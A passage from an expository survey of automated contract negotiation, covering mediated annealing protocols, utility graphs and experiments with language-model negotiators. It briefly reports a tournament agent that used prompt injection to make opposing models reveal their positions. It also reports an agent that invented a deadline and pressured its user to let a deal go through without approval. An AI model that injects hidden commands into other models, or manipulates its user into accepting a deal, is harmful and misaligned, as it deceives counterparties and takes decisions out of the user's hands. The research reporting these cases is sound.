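| Hill-climber | Hill-climber | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Hill-climber | Annealer | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Annealer | Annealer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Annealing works very well when both agents use it, but badly for an agent that uses it alone. At a high temperature the annealer accepts almost any change, while the hill-climber vetoes every change that doesn't benefit it, so the draft moves steadily towards contracts that are better for the hill-climber. By the time the annealer cools down and becomes selective, the draft is close to a peak in the hill-climber's utility, and the hill-climber vetoes any move away from that peak. Hill-climbing is therefore the better choice for each agent whatever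 the other does, but two hill-climbers do worse than two annealers, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma.

An annealer could stop making concessions once it noticed its opponent rejecting too many proposals, but the difference in voting becomes clear only after several hundred proposals. In the simulations, the first 100 had already fixed between 40% and 60% of the final total. Starting at a lower temperature protected the annealer, but the results were only slightly better than those of two hill-climbers.

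Klein and colleagues solved this by having the mediator do the annealing while the agents stay selfish. Plain yes-or-no votes gave the mediator too little information, so the agents also label each vote as strong or weak. A strong acceptance counts as 1, a weak acceptance as 0, a weak rejection as −1 and a strong rejection as −2. The mediator adopts a draft as the basis for the next one if the two votes add up to zero or more, so one agent's strong acceptance is enough to pass a draft that the other weakly rejects. It also adopts some drafts with negative totals, but less often as time passes. The resulting contracts averaged about 99% of the highest possible combined utility.

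This gives agents a reason to call every vote strong. Limiting the number of strong votes didn't work, because an agent that exaggerated could save them for the end. The method that worked counted how often each agent got its way over the other's objection and never let either get more than three ahead.

| Voting | Results without the limit | Results with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.84 each | 0.84 each |
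| One exaggerates | exaggerator 0.93, honest agent 0.66 | exaggerator 0.78, honest agent 0.81 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81 each | 0.79 each |

With the limit, honesty is better against either kind of opponent. An exaggerator uses up its wins on changes that gain it little, while an honest agent wins mainly when it has a lot to gain. Klein and colleagues tried several patterns of exaggeration, including lying only near the end, and honesty did better than all of them. This is good evidence against the patterns they tested, but a more sophisticated one could still do better than honesty.

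The method is also slow. Annealing agents needed about 800 proposals to converge, compared with about 100 for hill-climbers. Software can vote on 800 proposals, but few managers would, and the other side or the mediator learns something about the voter's preferences from each vote.

### Bids for regions of the contract space

In the 2007 protocol that Ito, Hattori and Klein present in *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, the agents do most of the searching in private. The paper's example is engineers designing a car, who can't simply add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine. Each agent describes its preferences as a list of conditions with points attached, and a contract scores the points for every condition it meets. The list captures interdependence because a single condition can cover several issues. Marsa-Maestre, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *From Problems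 to Protocols*, point out that such lists can describe any utility function over issues with discrete values, if necessary by giving every contract its own condition.

Suppose the price is fixed, and the buyer and the supplier have the following conditions for delivery (in whole weeks) and warranty (in whole years). A point is worth £100 to either side, so the mediator can add their scores.

| Party | Condition | Points |
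|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Delivery by week 4 | 35 |
| Buyer | Delivery by week 8 and a warranty of at least two years | 25 |
| Supplier | Delivery in week 7 or later | 40 |
| Supplier | Delivery in week 7 or later and a one-year warranty | 30 |
| Supplier | Delivery in weeks 4 to 6 and a warranty of at most two years | 50 |

A gap in the supplier's schedule in weeks 4 to 6 might explain why it doesn't simply prefer later delivery. The protocol has four steps.

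1. Each agent picks a number of contracts at random.
2. From each one, it uses simulated annealing to find a nearby contract that scores well for itself. It accepts temporary losses only in its own calculations, so nobody can exploit them.
3. It notes which conditions each good contract meets and bids for the whole region where all of those conditions hold, stating the points. It drops bids below a minimum score.
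4. The mediator looks for bids from different agents whose regions overlap, and picks the overlap with the highest total.

The buyer's best region is delivery by week 4 with a warranty of at least two years, worth 60 points. The supplier's is delivery in week 7 or later with a one-year warranty, worth 70. These regions don't overlap, but the supplier also bids 50 for delivery in weeks 4 to 6 with a warranty of at most two years. That region overlaps with the buyer's best one only at delivery in exactly four weeks with a two-year warranty, for a total of 110. The buyer's 25-point bid for its second condition also overlaps with the supplier's 40-point bid for late delivery, for a total of only 65.

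If each agent had sent only its best bid, the mediator would have found no deal. Sending more bids reduces that risk but gives the mediator more combinations to check. With a thousand bids each, two agents produce a million combinations and four produce 10¹². Random sampling can also miss a narrow region, such as the contracts that meet a condition satisfied by only one delivery date.

The highest total is also meaningful only if agents bid honestly, and their bids reveal a good deal about their utilities. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2008) warn in *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations* that agents that reveal their utilities will be at a disadvantage in later negotiations.

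### Cutting the contract into groups

The third method takes advantage of the clauses that don't affect each other. A utility graph has a point for each clause and a line between any two that interact, and every point and line has a number. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues give an example with three items worth 5, 3 and 4 separately. One pair is worth 2 more together and another pair 3 less, so all three are worth 11. If the score is additive, the graph has no lines. If three or more clauses interact as a group, a single link can join them all.

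Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, use such graphs to divide the search. Suppose a contract has 21 clauses, with two groups of ten that affect each other only through the remaining one. For instance, ten clauses might concern manufacturing and ten might concern maintenance, and the linking clause might decide whether the supplier's own engineers install the parts. Checking every contract takes 2²¹, or 2,097,152, evaluations. The alternative is much shorter:

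1. Leave the linking clause out. Find the best of the 1,024 combinations in the first group, then the best of the 1,024 in the second.
2. Put the linking clause in and do the same again.
3. Compare the two totals.

This takes 2 × (1,024 + 1,024), or 4,096, evaluations and is certain to find the best contract. Once the linking clause is fixed, no term in the utility function contains clauses from both groups, so the choice in one can't change the best choice in the other. With *c* linking clauses and groups of sizes *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the number of evaluations is

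2^*c* × (2^*p*₁ + … + 2^*p*ₘ)

The method aims for the highest combined utility and shares the gain through a payment between the parties, so it too needs scores in money. The mediator first merges the two parties' graphs, since a clause that is isolated for the buyer may be linked to several others for the supplier. A standard program then looks for cuts that divide the merged graph into groups. Larger groups take longer to search, but smaller ones require more linking clauses, each of which doubles the work. For graphs of 1,000 clauses, Robu and Klein found that about 40 groups was the best compromise.

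They also compared three kinds of randomly generated graph with 50 clauses and 50 links. In a scale-free graph, a few clauses have many links and most have one or two. In a small-world graph, most links join neighbours and a few join clauses that are further apart. In a random graph, any two clauses are equally likely to be linked.

| Graph | Average queries | Linking clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | about 61,000 | 2 to 4 |
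| Small-world | about 142,000 | 4 to 5 |
| Random | about 807,000 | 8 to 10 |

All three are tiny compared with the 10¹⁵ possible contracts. The paper gives the number of graphs averaged as 10 in one place and 100 in another, which affects the averages' precision but hardly matters for differences this large. Its first worked example appears to contain another misprint, since the buyer's formula repeats one term and omits the fourth clause, which the stated best contract includes.

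Each query here is a value query, which asks what a particular combination is worth. Comparison queries, which ask only which of two combinations a party prefers, are easier to answer and reveal less, but the mediator needs about 4 to 5.5 times as many. It can't add the parties' utilities together from comparisons, so instead of keeping a single best total for each group, as it can with values, it has to keep every combination that isn't worse for both sides and merge these lists across the groups.

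The results for the largest contracts need more caution, because Robu and Klein ran complete negotiations only for up to 200 clauses and calculated the figures for 500, 1,000 and 2,000. They also report that only about 2.5% of clauses were linking clauses in scale-free graphs of up to 10,000 clauses. At 10,000 clauses that is 250 linking clauses, and under their formula the search would have to try all 2²⁵⁰ settings of them, or about 10⁷⁵. They suggest that negotiations of this size may be manageable, but the search could finish only by splitting the graph repeatedly, which they mention as a possible improvement.

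The density of dependencies between clauses matters even more than the size of the contract. In Klein and colleagues' earlier simulations, every clause interacted with every other, so no small set of clauses would separate the rest into independent groups. Negotiators can still use annealing on such a contract, but it does not guarantee the best result.

### Real contracts and real people

All three methods handle dependencies between clauses, but nobody seems to have measured how common these are in real contracts. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues call dependencies between issues "ubiquitous in real-life negotiations" and give the example of a stereo system, where the right tuner depends on the speakers. They also observe that researchers have mostly tested negotiation software on problems without dependencies. Robu and Klein expect real preferences to form sparse, often scale-free graphs because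 such graphs are common on the web and in commerce. However, those graphs record things like links between pages and purchases of products, and don't show how a buyer's preference for one clause depends on another. The method's best results therefore rest on an untested assumption about contracts.

There is better reason to expect small values of *k*. Chevaleyre and colleagues argue that the larger a group of items, the harder it is to judge what the whole group adds beyond its parts. A model limited to pairs may therefore leave out little that a negotiator could have stated. It could still leave out something important, such as the joint value of three safety clauses that are useless unless the contract contains all of them.

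A party would not have to answer all 61,000 questions itself, which nobody could do. If only pairs of clauses interact and the mediator already knows which pairs, as Robu and Klein's method assumes, a party to a contract with 50 clauses and 50 linked pairs can describe its whole utility function with 100 numbers, one for each clause and one for each linked pair. Software can do the remaining evaluations. If only pairs interact but nobody knows which ones, the party would have to supply 1,275 numbers, which would take days.

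The answers would also be less reliable than ordinary weights. The extra value of a pair is the value of both clauses together minus the value of each alone. If each of these three judgements could be wrong by £500, the result could be wrong by £1,500, enough to make a useful combination look harmful.

Pelegrina, Duarte and colleagues (2020), in *An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices*, avoid the questions by estimating the interactions from the options themselves. In their example, mathematics and physics grades tend to rise together, so the method treats the two subjects as partly redundant and ranks a student with even grades above one who excels at both. This may be a sensible way to avoid counting one talent twice, but it is risky in a negotiation. Even if suppliers that deliver fast also tend to offer long warranties, a buyer who gets fast delivery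 may still value a long warranty just as much.

When the dependent clauses form small groups, the buyer and the supplier have a much simpler remedy. They can treat tags and the link as a single issue with four possible settlements, scored 0, −1, −1 and 3, and add that score to the rest as before. This works for groups of two or three clauses, but a group of ten would have 1,024 settlements, too many to score by hand.

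## Language models as negotiators

The agents described so far have a built-in scoring function, so they always calculate with their principal's points. A language model receives its user's preferences as text in a prompt and negotiates by writing messages. Nothing forces it to add up the points before it replies, so it may calculate the trade-offs, guess them or ignore them.

A language model can be given its preferences as a table of points, as prose, or as both. In a multi-party game described in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), one party's prompt lists points for four options on each of five issues. It adds a sentence saying that the party's top priority, which scores 44, is worth clearly more than any other single option. The sentence is true, but it omits that the second-best option on the same issue scores 27, more than the best option on any other issue. An agent given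 only the sentence might give up 25 points on other issues to avoid losing 17 on this one.

### A hiring contract with seven issues

Many tests give each side a private additive payoff table. The researchers have both tables, so they can compare the models' agreements with the best contracts available. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model play a manager and a job candidate. Each turn consisted of a message and a structured proposal, so a program could score every offer without interpreting the prose. Each side also had an outside option worth 4,500 points.

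| Issue | Range | Manager's points at stake | Candidate's points at stake | Settlement with the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $30,000 to $44,000 | 4,800 | 4,800 | any |
| Location | Los Angeles to El Paso | 2,800 | 2,800 | any |
| Start date | 1 August to 1 October | 4,000 | 1,200 | 1 August |
| Vacation | 0 to 10 days | 1,200 | 4,000 | 10 days |
| First salary review | after 1 to 12 months | 1,500 | 2,500 | after 1 month |
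| Insurance | from day hired to 3 months later | 225 | 900 | day hired |
| Training budget | $0 to $2,500 | 1,800 | 3,000 | $2,500 |

The two sides want opposite things on every issue except the training budget, where both prefer $2,500. Suppose they settle near the middle on every issue: $39,000, Albuquerque, 1 September, five days' vacation, a review after three months, insurance after one month and a $1,500 training budget. The manager scores 8,275 and the candidate 10,500. If they keep the salary and location but choose the last column's settlement on everything else, the manager scores 9,600 and the candidate 14,200. The total rises from 18,775 to 23,800, the highest possible. Changing the salary or location only moves points from one side to the other, so the parties can use those two issues to divide the gain.

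The models' offers were well below that total. The table below gives the average first and last offers as a share of 23,800, for negotiations in which the agents were told the time limit only once. Reasoning tokens are the fragments of text that a model generates privately before writing its message.

| Model | Reasoning tokens per message | First offer | Last offer | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
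| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 84% | 79% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 65 | 84% | 82% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,498 | 80% | 88% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 1,792 | 83% | 90% | 1% |

By the end, GPT-4.1's offers were about as wasteful as the package in the middle. The two models that reasoned at length moved towards better packages during the negotiation, which suggests that they were calculating trade-offs. But Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message and its offers did not improve.

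### Running out of time

Most of those negotiations failed because time ran out. They lasted four, five or six minutes, and the simulation deducted the time it would take to speak each message at 150 words a minute. A typical 93-word message from GPT-5.1-chat-latest used up 37 seconds. When two of these agents knew only the total time, they closed 12 deals out of 300. When they were also told the seconds left with every message, they closed 97. The offers were no better, but the agents accepted them far more often. With a limit on turns instead of time, the same model reached agreement in at least 98% of negotiations.

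The last offers they refused were worth an average of about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 for their outside options. A classical agent avoids this mistake with one line of code that lowers its target as the deadline approaches.

Telling a language model about the time has less predictable effects. Agents closed more deals when they were repeatedly reminded to act with urgency, without any figures, than when they were given a countdown. In May 2026 Sehgal and colleagues also tried instructing the agents to keep track of the time themselves. This raised the closing rate of GPT-5.1-chat-latest from 2% to 36%, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than with no instruction. In a second, harder scenario, even agents with a countdown closed at most 5% of deals.

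Delay can also waste value when the parties do agree. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining and compared the models with an ideal Bayesian bargainer. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible gain, but they took three rounds on average, while the ideal bargainer took 1.25. After the researchers counted the loss from delay, the models' share of the possible gain fell to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the ideal bargainer.

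### From priorities to trades

A model may understand what the other side wants and still fail to use that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. Each side's utility was a private weighted sum. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran 100 trials of each kind with Qwen3-235B, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, and read the models' private reasoning as well as their offers.

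Informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, but often failed to gain from knowing them. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's utility rose and the seller's fell. In the running example, a supplier in that position learns that the buyer cares about speed and offers delivery four weeks sooner without asking for a higher price.

Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each new offer moved towards what the agent thought the other side wanted, and how far it moved towards the agent's own top priorities. A good trade scores well on both measures, but the agents' concessions often came without a matching gain. The final contracts depended much more on the first price mentioned than on the agents' weights. Requiring each agent to name something to give and something to ask for made individual offers look more strategic, but did not make the contracts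 more efficient.

The design may have encouraged generosity by setting each agent's reservation value at the utility of its worst feasible contract. Almost any deal was therefore better than none, and an agent had little reason to threaten to leave. This could explain some of the soft bargaining, but not why agents missed trades that would have helped both sides.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses a simpler test that makes the missed gain easy to see. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, each unit of A is worth 2 points to the first agent and 1 to the second, while each unit of B is worth 1 point to the first and 2 to the second.

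| Division | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each agent | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| First agent gets 57 of A and 43 of B | 157 | 157 | 314 |
| First agent gets all of A, second gets all of B | 200 | 200 | 400 |

An even split captures only 75% of the possible total, although it looks fair. When two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, negotiated in free conversation, their agreements averaged 75% and 76%. In one transcript, the agents apparently noticed which good each preferred, but they moved only a few units toward giving each agent more of that good and ended with a division of 57 and 43.

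Other results are more favourable. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) listed every possible contract in its simpler environments and found that several pairs of models had negotiated contracts on or close to the exact efficient frontier. These environments had no uncertainty about performance, and each result averaged only three contracts. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models can handle many issues over many rounds and infer undisclosed priorities from dialogue, but are weaker at the reasoning that creates joint gains.

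### Agreements that have to be carried out

Scoring a contract also means assuming that the parties can do what they promised. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents represent six invented countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's imports. A program turns each signed agreement into policy, rejects impossible terms, and simulates what the exporters can deliver. Giving one supplier a 30% share leaves 70% for the others, so a deal between two countries also affects the rest. The final score combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and whether countries obtained the supplies they needed.

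| Agent | Proposals agreed | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Model with a prompt | 75% | 57.1 |
| Model with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

TACTIC, the researchers' own agent, records what each agreement delivered and revises its plans accordingly. Over 20 successive games its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version with no memory of earlier games reached 65.2. The two versions were otherwise the same and began at almost the same level, so the comparison is good evidence that feedback on results helps.

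Kong and colleagues conclude that agreement rates are a poor guide to value. Their table only partly supports this, because agreement rates rank the five agents in the same order as the final scores. However, the rates do not show how far apart the scores are. The step from 80% to 85% agreement came with a gain of 8.6 points, almost as much as the step from 35% to 75%. They also acknowledge that they designed the agent and the benchmark together, which may favour TACTIC.

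### Bargaining over price alone

When price is the only issue, an agent has no trade-offs between issues to calculate. It only needs to compare each offer with its limit and push for a better one. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 such negotiations among five models from 2025 in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. The models made binding offers through a separate command and had instructions in the prompt to check their utility before acting.

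Under these conditions, the models broke their limits in fewer than 1% of negotiations where a worthwhile deal existed. OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, then conceded quickly enough to close 96% of its deals and keep 77% of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share of the gain, 24%, but still closed the fewest deals, 86%.

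Models kept to their price limits less reliably when no price could suit both sides. In those cases, GPT-4.1 as a seller sold below its cost in 11.5% of negotiations against o3. Training smaller models to imitate examples of successful bargaining roughly doubled their share of the gain, but they closed fewer deals. Later training by trial and error increased the number of deals again but reduced their share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a bad price.

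Dedicated programs still have an advantage in this simple setting, at least over modest models. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues compared nine language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, against the two strongest conventional negotiators in their simulated freight market. The language models lost 32 of the 36 comparisons and won none. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, made the highest average profit of any shipper, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another, DeepSeek-R1 70B, matched with a partner only 2.5% of the time because it often took longer than the 90 seconds allowed on the researchers' single workstation.

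Newer models have surpassed all those named in these experiments, so the failure rates should not be taken as limits on what language models can do. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the two strongest models led in both roles, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that more capable models created more value. Current models probably miss fewer trades, but the experiments provide no way to estimate how many fewer.

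### A tournament of prompts

The same model can negotiate very differently with different instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other. The roughly 120,000 negotiations covered a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair.

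The researchers had another model rate how warm and how dominant each prompt was. Warm agents created more value and earned more points in the lease and job negotiations, mainly because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant ones earned more. This is the familiar tension between creating and claiming value. The ratings can't establish that warmth itself caused the results, because people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better instructions in other ways.

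The prompt with the best overall results instructed the agent to prepare before speaking by ranking its goals, putting numbers on the issues, setting a walk-away point, and considering what the other side might want. Raiffa recommends much the same preparation to people. The agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

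The agent that claimed the most value relied on prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other model reveal its negotiating position. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the tournament, which counted against it in the overall ranking. Revealing a reservation value this way would harm a buyer more than an unpleasant negotiation would. A language model processes its secret payoff table and its opponent's messages as the same kind of text, so an instruction to keep the table secret offers limited protection. The winning preparation prompt included safeguards against such attacks.

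### Adding a solver

If a model writes well but calculates unreliably, one remedy is to let it talk while another program works out the offers. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built such a hybrid for a game in which two campers divide packages of firewood, food and water. The model asks about the other camper's priorities and checks the answers against that camper's offers. It then passes the estimated points to a linear-programming solver, which finds the division that maximises

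*S*ₐ + (1 − λ)*S*ₚ, subject to *S*ₐ ≤ *S*ₘₐₓ

Here *S*ₐ is the agent's score, *S*ₚ is the partner's estimated score and *S*ₘₐₓ is the most the agent will ask for at this stage. The model sets λ to match the partner's behaviour. The value averages about 0.9 when the partner has become greedier and 0.3 when it has become more generous.

Suppose there are three packages each of firewood, food and water, worth 5, 4 and 3 points a package to the agent and 3, 4 and 5 to the partner. If λ is 0.5 and the agent's request is capped at 27 points, the solver keeps all the firewood and food and gives away all the water. The agent scores 27 and the partner 15. The solver gives away water first because the agent loses 3 points per package while the partner gains 5, which is the same ratio rule that finds efficient contracts. The solver repeats the calculation with slightly different settings, and the model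 picks one of the results by assessing how likely the partner is to accept each one and how well each fits its tactics.

The researchers compared the full system with a version that lacked the whole offer-making framework.

| | With ASTRA | Without ASTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's score in agreed deals | 24.31 | 20.75 |
| Partner's score in agreed deals | 14.50 | 16.83 |
| Negotiations abandoned | 16% | 4% |
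| Agent's score in all negotiations | 21.22 | 20.12 |
| Partner's score in all negotiations | 12.98 | 16.36 |

Counting only agreed deals makes the system look much better than it was. Over all negotiations, it raised the agent's score by about one point and lowered the partner's by more than three. The averages imply that failed talks were worth 5 points to each side, so walking away meant a low score. Against a partner instructed to be greedy, the agent walked away 85% of the time and averaged 7.9 points.

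The fault probably lies in a rule, separate from the solver, that makes the agent leave if its partner makes no concession for three turns, even if the offer on the table is worth far more than 5 points. Kwon and colleagues justify this rule as protecting bargaining power and reputation, which might matter in repeated negotiations. In a single negotiation, leaving in this way violates the principle that a party should accept any final offer above its reservation value.

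This comparison can't isolate the solver's contribution because it also removes the tactics and the selection of offers. A second set of trials varied how much the agent considered its partner's likely acceptance, but used the solver throughout. A proper test would keep everything else the same and let the model write the offers itself. More direct evidence for the solver is that its offers were close to the efficient frontier, while the unaided model sometimes proposed to divide more packages than existed or accepted a worse offer than one it had already received. All of these results come from GPT-4o and models of the same period, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

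Albayaydh and Zhao tested a lighter form of assistance. They required offers to follow a fixed format and had a program check each message before delivering it. The format raised Llama 4 Scout's average from 76% to 84% of the possible total in agreed deals, and the checks added nothing. With Llama 3.1 8B, the format made almost no difference to the average, and the checks raised it slightly, to 78%. The checks made results more consistent, but they mostly test whether an offer is valid, so a valid division that wastes a quarter of the value can still pass.

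### Learning what the user wants

A solver computes exact offers from whatever weights it receives, even if the weights are wrong. The experiments avoid this problem by giving the model a finished payoff table, but a real user is more likely to describe their preferences in a few sentences.

Suppose the buyer tells its agent that price matters most, then delivery, and warranty only a little. Weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 fit that description, but so do 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the first set, delivery a week sooner is worth £4,000, and under the second about £1,400. If the first set is right but the agent guesses the second, it will refuse the supplier's offer to deliver two weeks sooner for £5,000, although the buyer would have paid up to £8,000.

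The agent can find out in conversation by asking, "Would you pay £5,000 more to have the goods two weeks sooner?" A yes means that a week is worth at least £2,500, which rules out the second set of weights and settles how to respond to the offer. The agent doesn't need exact weights, so it can ask only about trade-offs that would change its next move. It should still ask about amounts and ranges, because a conversation about what is "important" can produce the same errors as a badly designed form.

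Missing preferences are more dangerous than imprecise ones. If the supplier proposes payment a year in advance and the buyer's table has no points for payment dates, the concession doesn't change an additive score. Yet paying a year early on a £120,000 order would cost a buyer that borrows at 5% about £5,700. An agent should therefore refer any term without a score to its user.

Consulting the user has its own risks. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studied agents that negotiate over camping supplies for users with stated priorities. In one example, the proposed deal gave the user 21 points and the agent recognised that it should ask for approval. It then invented a two-minute time limit and threatened to finalise the deal unless the user objected. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to have the software around the model require the user's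 explicit approval before any deal is final.

Users may also lose by intervening too much. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people tried three kinds of help in a multi-party trading game: an advisor, a coach, and a delegate that negotiated on its own. They preferred the advisor but earned the most with the delegate. The researchers attribute the difference to people changing or ignoring good recommendations, since the underlying AI was equally capable in each case. This supports delegation when the agent has the right payoffs, but if its weights are wrong, the same interventions might save the user from a bad contract.

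### Evidence from real purchasing

Companies already use automated negotiators, but there is little independent evidence on how good the resulting contracts are. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using a platform from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled individually. This shows that a large buyer found the software useful for deals that might otherwise have received no attention, but not that the software bargains better than a person. The system also predates nearly all the models tested above.

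Bergemann and colleagues mention FishBargain, a language-model agent that its developers tested with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different firms exchange messages and negotiate. This adoption is weak evidence that the agents bargain well, because the standard governs how they communicate, not whether their deals are efficient.

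A large buyer could get much better evidence from its own contract renewals. It could randomly assign similar ones to the software or to its purchasing staff, score both sets with the same template, and count the failed negotiations as well as the signed deals. It should also check a year later whether the goods arrived on time, because suppliers can easily promise an automated buyer delivery dates they don't expect to meet.
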